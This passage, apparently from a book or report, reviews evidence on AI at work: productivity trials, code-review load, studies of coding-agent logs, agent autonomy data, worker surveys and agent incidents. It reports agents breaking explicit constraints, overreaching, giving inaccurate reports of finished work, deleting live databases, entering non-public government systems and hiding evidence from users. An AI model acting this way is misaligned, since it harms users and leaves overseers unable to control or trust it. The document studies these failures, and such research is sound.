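Few employers have an outcome measure as good as interval cancers, especially for creative work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble develop ideas for real product problems. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

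People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those from pairs working without it. Research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones when they worked without AI, but both groups produced more balanced proposals with it. People who used AI also reported more positive feelings about the work.

The company supplied the problems, and judges rated the proposals. Because participants were randomly assigned, the results are good evidence that AI improved the ratings, which is augmentation. The experiment did not have AI work alone, so it could not test for synergy, which laboratory experiments had not found on average. The ratings are also only a proxy for whether people will buy the product. They do not count what two colleagues learn from each other and bring to their next project, so they are not enough to show that one person with AI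 can replace a pair.

### Developers who thought they were faster

AI tools can increase the number of lines or changes in software without getting more done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing. This makes software work harder to measure than it seems, even though every change leaves a record. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoided this problem in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) by fixing the tasks in advance and measuring how long each took.

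Sixteen developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Random assignment determined whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. The developers recorded how long each task took, including any corrections made after another developer reviewed the work. They had chosen the goals themselves, and each project's usual review process maintained quality.

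On average, tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI than when they could not, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Beforehand, the developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24 per cent, while experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39 and 38 per cent respectively. After the tasks, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20 per cent.

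The 19 per cent figure is now mainly of historical interest. Most of the developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which several newer generations of models have since replaced. They were also working on projects they knew very well, which averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, so the AI had less to offer them than it might offer a newcomer. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is of more lasting interest, because it shows that people can misjudge whether AI has helped them.

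The developers recorded their own times, which could have introduced errors, but such errors are unlikely to explain the slowdown. Developers who believed that AI was saving them time would, if anything, have recorded too little time for the AI tasks.

### A follow-up without a fair comparison

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published the raw results in February and warned that they were unreliable.

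| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both confidence intervals include zero effect. The more serious problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

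A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 10 hours each without AI and 9 with it, and two that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 with it. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37 per cent. If she submits only the first eight, the trial will measure a saving of 10 per cent. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks she submits.

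METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made recruitment harder. Some developers did not finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others had trouble saying how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. Some also said the quality of the finished work differed between tasks done with AI and tasks done without it.

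METR thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that the missing tasks make its estimates too low. But it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup. It has considered shorter, more intensive trials with better pay, and trials in which each person works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The second design would stop people from holding back individual tasks, but those who refuse to work without AI would still not take part.

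More recent evidence on developers comes from records of their ordinary work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) follow a company through a large increase in AI use, without random assignment. Their review of earlier research still cites METR's 2025 result and mentions no later METR trial.

### From code written to software used

A developer saves a group of related changes as a "commit", then bundles commits into a "pull request", a request for colleagues to check the changes and add them to the shared code. Users get the changes when the project publishes a new version, called a release.

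In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured AI's effects at each of these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types, to agents that carry out a task unsupervised. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all of them.

| What was counted | Increase after adopting AI tools |
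|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 17 times as many |
| Files changed | About 290% |
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The increase shrinks at almost every stage. Demirer and colleagues explain that people still have to check and combine what the AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one can't easily make up for less of the other.

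A simplified version of their model shows what this implies. Let *A* be the amount of code coming in and *H* the human effort available to process it, each set to 1 at the start. If the two have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling *A* while *H* stays the same raises output by about 21 per cent. Multiplying *A* by ten raises it by 26 per cent, and adding even more code cannot raise it further. Once code is plentiful, only more human effort, or less need for it, would raise output further.

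Even a release is only a proxy for useful software, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including the Apple and Google app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. A growing share of new apps attracted hardly any users. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data are consistent with either explanation. So far there is little evidence that software users have benefited, although there is clear evidence that developers have.

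The causal evidence is weaker than in a randomised trial. Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The two groups' activity had followed similar trends before adoption, and the researchers also ran the same test on coding tools that did not use AI. These checks make it less likely that adopters were simply busier people, but some developers may still have adopted a tool because they were about to start a big project, which would have increased their output anyway. The study also relies mainly on public code, so it leaves out much of the software that companies write for their own use. The marketplace figures are trends over time, so they do not show what AI caused.

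### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. Productivity meant the number of merged pull requests (changes accepted into the shared code) per engineer per month. He and colleagues studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

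The company reached its target after ten months. Developers who were active in a given month averaged 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of the increase, because other things at the company changed too.

To estimate AI's effect on output, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they adopted AI tools with the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if one developer's output rose by 30 per cent while her coworkers' rose by 10 per cent, they would attribute an increase of about 18 per cent to AI (1.3 divided by 1.1). They estimated that by April 2026, AI use had raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Output rose by about 12 per cent when developers started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came as they used it more.

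He and colleagues call this strong evidence that AI use increased output, but they are less sure by how much. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, put the average gain at roughly 14 and 18 per cent, but neither result was statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers argue that these methods underestimate a benefit that grows with use. But productive developers may use AI more because they have more to do, which would make AI look more effective than it is.

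He and colleagues found little sign that the target led developers to game the number, for instance by splitting one change into several. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and developers produced more new features and bug fixes, not just routine maintenance. Working on more days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But these checks do not measure how useful the extra code was.

Output rose by about 44 per cent in newer parts of the code and by a non-significant 12 per cent in parts that dated from before 2022, which is broadly consistent with the slowdown METR found in mature projects. Managers, many of whom had written little code before, had the largest proportional gain. The company's spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Because the company placed no limit on AI spending and had many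 new projects, He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

### One person's gain, another's reviewing load

Suppose a developer submits 20 pull requests a month and a colleague spends 15 minutes reviewing each, or five hours in total. If AI lets the developer submit 40, the colleague needs ten hours, and more if the changes are longer. A study that measures only the developer's output will record a doubling and miss the five extra hours of review. METR's trial similarly counted the time developers spent on their own tasks but not the time others spent reviewing that work.

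At the company He and colleagues studied, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The load per reviewer therefore doubled. The company coped mainly by having AI review the code:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
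| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers continued to work carefully. The share of pull requests with written human comments fell from 39 to 21 per cent, but because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, the number with such comments rose by about two thirds. The number without them roughly quadrupled. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled.

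The target did not include careful reviewing, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes suggests why that is risky. The damage in this case is hard to judge. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings suggest that quality did not drop suddenly, but they would not reveal code that works today but that nobody at the company understands well enough to repair next year.

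He and colleagues report the company-wide changes in reviewing as trends and do not estimate how much of them AI caused. The link is still fairly direct, since with more pull requests per reviewer, each has more to review or pass over. The researchers also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance, though they needed no more rounds of revision. The AI-written ones may have been more complex in ways the researchers could not measure.

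*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers with heavy reviewing loads and describes how overload can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Some people in the industry see human review as the obstacle to faster work, and the company StrongDM tells its AI agents that humans must not review the code. Others insist that a person should remain accountable at every step.

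*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people in public AI research projects were typically less likely to review AI-written pull requests than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few very active contributors rather than a general tendency to accept AI-written code without review. Human review did become less common overall as signs of automation increased, but this trend cannot establish that AI was the cause.

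He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, alongside any output target, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review. The review targets would make reviewers' work visible to whoever sets the objective, but they would be proxies too. For example, a reviewer with a comment quota could meet it by commenting on spelling.

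## Records of AI agents working with real users

He and colleagues could count the code changes people reviewed, but those counts do not show what each developer had asked the AI tools to do. Conversation logs can include those requests. If the ward manager types "spread the nights fairly", receives rota A and replies "No, the same three nurses have twelve nights each", the log contains her instruction, the agent's action and her objection.

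Her reply is an example of pushback, a message in which a user corrects or objects to what an agent did. Researchers can search logs for pushback to find where an agent departed from what its user wanted, without guessing at the user's goal. Most of this evidence comes from software development, because programmers adopted agents early and some publish their logs.

### Searching 20,574 sessions for objections

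*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories (project folders that keep a history of every change). A session is one conversation with a coding agent, plus the edits the agent made and the commands it ran. Developers published 14,789 of the sessions using a tool called SpecStory, between September 2024 and April 2026. The other 5,785 came from the first release of SWE-chat, a dataset described below. About three fifths of the sessions took place in a code editor and the rest on the command line, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks.

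The study counts misalignment only when an agent departed from what the developer asked for or evidently meant, and the developer then objected. It leaves out deeper matters such as the developer's values, because chat logs are poor evidence of them. A language model, GPT-5.4, did most of the reading:

1. It read each session as a whole, since an objection in the eighth message may make sense only in light of an instruction in the third. For each breakdown, it wrote a short record with quotations from the log.
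2. In a second pass, it checked whether the quotations supported each record. This reduced 29,896 records to 16,118 episodes.
3. It labelled each episode by form, cause, cost and resolution. An episode could have more than one form.

The second pass removed almost half of the records. Many of those removed reflected the model's own standard for how an agent should behave, although the developer had not complained. Others depended on events outside the log, such as edits the agent might have made that the chat did not record.

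Two experts then read 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93 per cent of them genuine. They also read 30 whole sessions to see what the model had missed, and gave it an average of 1.77 out of 2 for completeness. The model's labels were less reliable, matching the experts' agreed label 84 per cent of the time for form, 72 per cent for cause and 64 per cent for severity. The experts themselves initially agreed on severity in only 71 per cent of cases.

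| What went wrong | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint | 38% | Told to make a minimal change so that one database column could be empty, the agent built a full migration process |
| Misread intent | 27% | Asked to split a page of results into several pages, it made one page that scrolled endlessly |
| Inaccurate self-report | 23% | It reported that all ten parts of a task were finished and working, and the developer immediately ran into an error |
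| Faulty code | 18% | It added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Wrong diagnosis | 12% | It blamed outdated settings for an error in files that it insisted did not exist |
| Overreach | 10% | Asked why one slide was in landscape format, it changed the format of the slides |
| Failed command | 3% | It used a command that did not work on the developer's system |

Incomplete instructions explain some of these failures. In 44 per cent of the episodes of misread intent, the developer had left out something important, and the agent could have asked about it before acting. But Tang and colleagues attribute 74 per cent of broken constraints, the largest group of failures, to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. On the ward, this would be like a manager writing "nobody works more than six nights" and getting a rota that gives someone twelve.

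The label "failure to follow instructions" describes these cases more than it explains them, since the model also used it when no more specific cause fitted. The 38 per cent may also overstate how common these failures are, because people tend to complain when an agent ignores an explicit instruction but may fix a small bug themselves without mentioning it. The table therefore shows what developers objected to, which may differ from what went wrong most often.

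### Who noticed, and what it cost

In 90.5 per cent of episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Another 8.4 per cent involved damage that was easy to reverse, such as code that no longer ran. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent had exceeded an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do. One developer wanted people to be able to log in without a password. The developer reported that the agent's changes destroyed existing user data and that its next set of changes would have deleted the data again.

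The logs show a resolution for 1,504 episodes, or about 9 per cent. In 91 per cent of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 6 per cent, and the agent corrected itself in 3 per cent. The self-correction figure is low partly because a mistake the agent notices and fixes before anyone complains doesn't count as an episode. Episodes without a recorded resolution didn't necessarily end badly, since people rarely write back to confirm that something now works.

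Tang and colleagues argue that damage stayed low because developers were watching, and that this protection will weaken as people delegate longer tasks. Their comparison of code editors with the command line fits that view. Episodes were more frequent in editors, at about 13 per 100 user messages against 5 on the command line, but damage spread further when it occurred on the command line. It affected the wider project, such as a live website, in 31 per cent of command-line cases, against 13 per cent in editors, and outside systems in 8 per cent, against 2 per cent. But developers used different agents for different tasks in the two settings, so the comparison cannot show that less supervision caused the difference.

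Trouble also tended to continue from one session to the next. A session had a 52 per cent chance of containing an episode if the previous session in the same repository had at least one, compared with 34 per cent if it had none.

#### The change over time

Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per user message fell. Broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of episodes, while the shares of faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach fell.

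A problem can make up a larger share of episodes while becoming less common. Suppose episodes fell from 100 to 60 per 1,000 messages, while the share involving broken constraints rose from 30 to 45 per cent. Broken constraints would still have fallen from 30 to 27 per 1,000 messages.

Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards code that passes tests, while respect for a developer's constraints and honest reporting are harder to score. If so, AI developers are improving what their proxy objective measures faster than what it leaves out. This explanation is plausible, but chat logs don't show how the models were trained. The evidence is also stronger for broken constraints, whose share rose significantly both in editors and on the command line. The rise in inaccurate self-reports was not significant in either setting alone, so the growing number of command-line sessions may account for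 part of it.

The overall fall is also open to doubt, because dissatisfied users do not always object. Suppose agents make 100 mistakes in each of two months. Developers complain about 40 of them in the first month, then learn that fixing things by hand is quicker and complain about only 25 in the second. Judging by the logs, the agents would appear to have improved a lot, even though they were no better.

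### Interruptions and discarded code

The dataset that supplied a quarter of those sessions has since more than tripled in size. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that records each session and links it to the code the developer finally saved, so researchers can trace individual lines to a person or an agent.

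About 69 per cent of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In those sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns (a turn is one user message and the work that follows it) and pushed back in 45.7 per cent. They did one or the other in half of all turns, while the agent stopped to ask them a question in about 3 per cent.

This rate of pushback is far higher than the 5 episodes per 100 messages that Tang and colleagues found on the command line, mainly because the two studies count different things. Baumann and colleagues include every correction, rejection and report of a failure, even when the user is supplying information the agent never had. Their figure measures how much people steer the agents, and doesn't show that agents pursue the wrong goal half the time. A language model rated 87.5 per cent of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. A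 ward manager, for example, might correct four drafts and still end up with a good rota.

Of the code that agents wrote, 59.4 per cent survived into the version the developer saved. Developers chose not to keep most of the rest. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions and found that 92 had left no trace in the final code. In April, the survival rate in the smaller dataset was 44.3 per cent. Agents may have improved since then, but the users and tools in the dataset also changed.

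The share of an agent's code that developers keep is only a proxy for whether they got what they wanted. In 41 per cent of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the saved code, which is known as vibe coding. Developers kept 65 per cent of the agent's code in those sessions, compared with 56 per cent when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher rate could mean either better code or less checking. An automatic security scan gives some reason to suspect less checking. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded work, compared with 0.15 in joint work and 0.12 when people wrote all the code.

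Failed sessions are also more likely to be missing, because the log never reaches the public dataset if a developer gives up and discards everything. The average success rating was 73.2, but it would fall to 58.6 if one session in five had been discarded this way and deserved a zero. The dataset covers only public projects whose developers agreed to share their logs, so it excludes private work such as handling confidential hospital records. About 16 per cent of sessions come from the repository of Entire, the company that makes the logging tool.

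*SWE-Together* (2026) turns real coding sessions into repeatable tests with a simulated user. It reports that more capable agents needed fewer corrections, which supports treating fewer corrections as a sign of quality. But the tests work best when the user's goal is clear from the start, and the simulated user could not interrupt the agent or edit files.

### How much freedom users give an agent

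Companies that run agents can see private work too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the company's records of Claude Code and other software built on its models. This is a developer's account of its own product. Claude also did the classifying, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking it against the underlying conversations.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

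Claude Code normally asks for permission before each action, but users can approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with around 750 did it in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

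The figures fit that explanation, but they compare people with different amounts of experience, who may also differ in other ways. The approval data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025. A user would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time Anthropic published its results in February. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic also acknowledges that they may have attempted harder tasks.

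Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5 per cent came because users had changed their requirements. When Claude Code stopped itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of cases), and in 13 per cent of cases it stopped to clarify a vague request.

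Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite and called the difference surprising. The two studies cover different users and periods, and may also differ in what they count as a question. Neither shows whether the agent asked at the right moments, which matters more than how often it asked.

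Anthropic also examined a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built. It estimated that 73 per cent had some human involvement, but regards this as an upper limit because Claude tended to report involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Only 0.8 per cent of actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually test work before they release it. In other settings, someone may act on a mistaken message before it is corrected.

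### When users do not object

Researchers who look only for user pushback will miss problems that users are happy with. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which an AI assistant might lead people away from their own values or from an accurate view of their situation. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the study again used the company's own data, 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on its consumer service, Claude.ai.

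Sharma and colleagues define three kinds of risk. An assistant may distort a user's beliefs about reality, for example by confirming a delusion. A user may leave moral judgements to the assistant, or may hand over actions that should express the user's own values. They call these risks "disempowerment potential" because one can seldom tell from a single conversation what the user values or does afterwards.

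One Claude model screened out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest on each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. With only four levels, this is a lenient test, since a rating of "moderate" counts as close enough to a human's "severe".

Severe distortion of beliefs was the most common of the three risks, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the other two appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

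In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest and appeared to send the assistant's words unchanged. A few later regretted it and felt the messages had not really been theirs. Sharma and colleagues found signs that someone had acted on a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. They regard these as minimum figures, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

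Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risk more often than to others, so training a system on such ratings could encourage the behaviour. The researchers also tested a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred the riskier reply. But some people may want to defer to an assistant, and a high rating does not show that they are wrong to do so.

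The risk appeared to increase between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, so it may reflect a change in who gave ratings. The researchers do not attribute the increase to any particular model.

### Three cases of lost intention

Reports of single incidents can show how a reasonable request turns into an unwanted action, which aggregate figures cannot. But most of the details usually come from someone involved.

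#### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, publicly described building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it could still alter the live database. It deleted records on more than a thousand executives and companies, then wrongly told him that he could not restore them.

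Lemkin had clearly told the agent about the freeze, but only in the conversation, and nothing in the software enforced it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating live databases from the ones its agent uses during development. The case involved both a broken constraint and an inaccurate self-report, the two kinds of failure whose share grew in the coding logs.

A similar loss occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the live database and all the backups, causing a 30-hour outage.

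#### An offer accepted under "Always"

In September 2026, the technology reviewer Matt Robb was using Meta's agent, Muse, to sell a keyboard. The Indian newspaper Mint reports that the agent accepted an offer of $600 and gave the buyer Robb's address for collection. Robb then discovered that he had set a permission to "Always". He had thought Muse would still ask him before accepting an offer.

The agent stayed within the permission as the software defined it. The mismatch with Robb's intention arose earlier, when he chose a setting that covered more than he realised. Meta said that Muse had not breached any privacy controls, but promised to make the permission request clearer. This is a failure of common ground, since Robb and the people who designed the setting understood the same word differently. Similarly, a ward manager who lets an agent "always" send messages may have only reminders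 in mind, but the agent could also use that permission to offer overtime to the entire staff.

#### A search that went past the public pages

Also in September, OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service while researching public statistics. According to Mint, OpenAI explained that the model had trouble finding the information and then took actions it did not have permission to take. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed personal information, patient-level records or login details. The company has since restricted internet access and increased monitoring for similar evaluations.

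Here the agent kept to the goal but ignored a limit on how to reach it. A person asked to look up public statistics would normally assume that this did not include entering private systems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's robot made a similar mistake when it knocked over a vase that nobody had told it to avoid. The Australian government was not a principal and had no say in the task, so it could not have corrected the agent's instructions in advance.

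Lemkin, Robb and OpenAI each supplied the main account of their own incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that public reports usually leave out information investigators need, such as the agent's written reasoning or its browsing history. Some of that information is sensitive, so those who hold it have reason to keep it private. Without it, outsiders can often tell that an agent crossed a limit but not why.

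### Forty-four incidents and no rate

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a database of 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still reported that number after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

METR scores each incident on two scales, defined in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond the scope its user intended, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or hide evidence. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

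The inclusion rule leaves out tests that researchers designed to provoke misbehaviour. It would probably also leave out the Muse case, because the agent had no clear sign that Robb objected. The incidents came from these sources:

- METR's own tests of what AI systems can do supplied 18.
- Documents that Anthropic published about its models supplied 21.
- An OpenAI blog post supplied 3.
- Companies that asked to remain anonymous supplied 2.

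The Replit case seems to meet the rule, but it comes from none of these sources, so the database is clearly incomplete.

These 44 incidents can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out in the same period. METR found more than 100 successful attempts at cheating in its tests and included only those it considered most interesting. Nearly half the incidents come from Anthropic's published reports, but this may only mean that Anthropic described more of its incidents in enough detail to be included. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or chose not to report.

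The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. That would make the list more complete and the causes clearer. To calculate how often agents act against their users' intentions, researchers would also need to know how many tasks the agents carried out, and the companies hold most of that information.

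## Surveys of what people want from work shared with AI

Logs and incident reports cover what happens after someone has given a task to an agent. They seldom show whether the people who do that work wanted to share it with a machine, so researchers who want to know have to ask them. Often an employer has made the decision for them. The hospital, for example, could buy the rota agent without asking the ward manager whether she likes drawing up rotas, or the nurses whether they mind software proposing which weekends they work.

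### Which tasks workers would hand over

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which a team at Stanford University asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations which parts of their jobs they would give to AI. The team ran the survey between January and May 2025, recruiting workers through LinkedIn and the online platforms Prolific and Upwork. The survey covered 844 tasks that people can do on a computer. Each worker talked about their job in a short recorded interview, then rated only tasks they knew.

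The first question asked workers to suppose that an AI system could do a task completely. After considering whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their job, they rated how much they would want the system to do it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). The average rating was above 3, which Shao and colleagues counted as a positive attitude, for 46.1 per cent of the tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1 per cent of tasks averaged above 3, and some workers wanted help with tedious steps but not with the creative content.

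An average can hide disagreement. If four ward managers gave "draft the rota" a 5 and four gave it a 2, the task would average 3.5 and count as one that managers want to automate, even though half of them had little desire to automate it. The survey collected about eight ratings per task, so one or two people could change how a task was classified. Only about 13 per cent of tasks averaged at least 4 or at most 2.

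Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts judge how far existing systems could do each task. Combining the two ratings gives four zones:

- **Green light:** workers want automation, and AI can do the task.
- **Red light:** AI can do the task, but workers don't want it to.
- **R&D opportunity:** workers want automation, but AI can't do the task yet.
- **Low priority:** workers don't want automation, and AI can't do the task.

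The ward manager might put copying leave requests into the calendar in the green zone and telling a nurse that she can't have Christmas off in the red zone. Across all the tasks, workers' wishes correlated only weakly with what AI could do (0.17).

Investment didn't follow workers' wishes. Shao and colleagues used a language model to match companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, to the tasks their products might perform. Of these matches, 41 per cent fell in the two zones where workers didn't want automation. They call this a critical mismatch, but the average number of companies per task did not differ significantly between zones. The investor therefore seems to have chosen companies without regard to workers' wishes rather than against them, which is unsurprising if the companies' customers are mostly employers.

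There was a similar gap in use. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of conversations with Anthropic's Claude in an earlier analysis. Some of that gap may reflect the size of the occupations, since a small occupation would produce few conversations even if its workers were keen on automation.

The zones also depend on whom the researchers ask. Workers rated tasks they did themselves, so a ward manager could rate drafting the rota, but the nurses who work it could not. Patients might welcome the automation of a task in the red zone, so someone has to decide whose wishes count, as with any objective that serves several principals.

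### How much human involvement people want

Shao and colleagues' second question used what they call the Human Agency Scale.

| Level | Definition | Answer offered to workers |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI agent does the task alone | No collaboration needed |
| H2 | The agent needs a little human input to do its best | Limited collaboration |
| H3 | The two are equal partners and do better than either alone | Moderate collaboration |
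| H4 | The agent can't complete the task without human input | Considerable collaboration |
| H5 | The agent can't function without continuous human involvement | Essential collaboration |

Workers most often chose H3, an equal partnership with AI, in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group who mainly chose H5, where AI needs continuous human involvement. The experts thought AI could already do most tasks alone in 16 occupations, including computer programming and travel booking. Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9 per cent of tasks, and workers chose a higher level for 47.5 per cent.

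Shao and colleagues interpret this as a wish for more human involvement than the technology requires, and expect friction as AI improves. But the question was how much collaboration would be *needed* to do the task effectively, so workers could have chosen a high level simply because they doubted the software. The recorded interviews offer some evidence of such doubt. In them, 28 per cent of participants expressed fears or negative feelings about AI. Of these, 45 per cent were concerned that it was inaccurate or unreliable, the most common concern, compared with 23 per cent who were concerned about losing their jobs.

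If workers asked for involvement because they expected the AI to make mistakes, they should ask for less as systems improve. If they asked because they wanted to keep a say in their work, better systems will make the conflict worse, because employers will have less reason to keep them involved. A survey could distinguish these motives by asking people how much of the task they would keep if the AI made no more mistakes than they do.

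The popularity of H3 is also only weak evidence that equal partnership would work. H3 by definition includes synergy, which the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues did not find on average. The workers chose H3 as the middle of five answers about how much collaboration a task needed, without having tested it.

The experts agreed only moderately in their ratings, which describe the AI systems of early 2025. As AI improves, tasks move from the low-priority zone to the red zone even if nobody's wishes change, so the number of tasks that AI can do against workers' wishes has probably grown since the survey. Shao and colleagues say that tracking this change would require repeating the survey.

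### What people say they do with AI

Anthropic has also surveyed workers, using a version of Claude as the interviewer. In the first study, Anthropic (2025) interviewed 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. Of these, 1,000 worked in a general range of occupations, 125 were scientists and 125 did creative work. In the general group, 86 per cent said that AI saved them time, and 55 per cent expressed anxiety about what it would do to their future.

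About 65 per cent of participants described AI's main role in their work as "augmentative", Anthropic's term for AI working on tasks with people, and 35 per cent said it did tasks for them. Anthropic's logs of Claude conversations were more evenly split, with 47 per cent collaborative and 49 per cent automated. By November 2025 the collaborative share in the logs had reached 52 per cent, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*.

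Anthropic suggests several reasons for the gap. The interviewees may differ from typical Claude users, or use other companies' products for other tasks. People may rework an answer after the chat ends, which the chat log would not record. They may also think of their use as more collaborative than it is.

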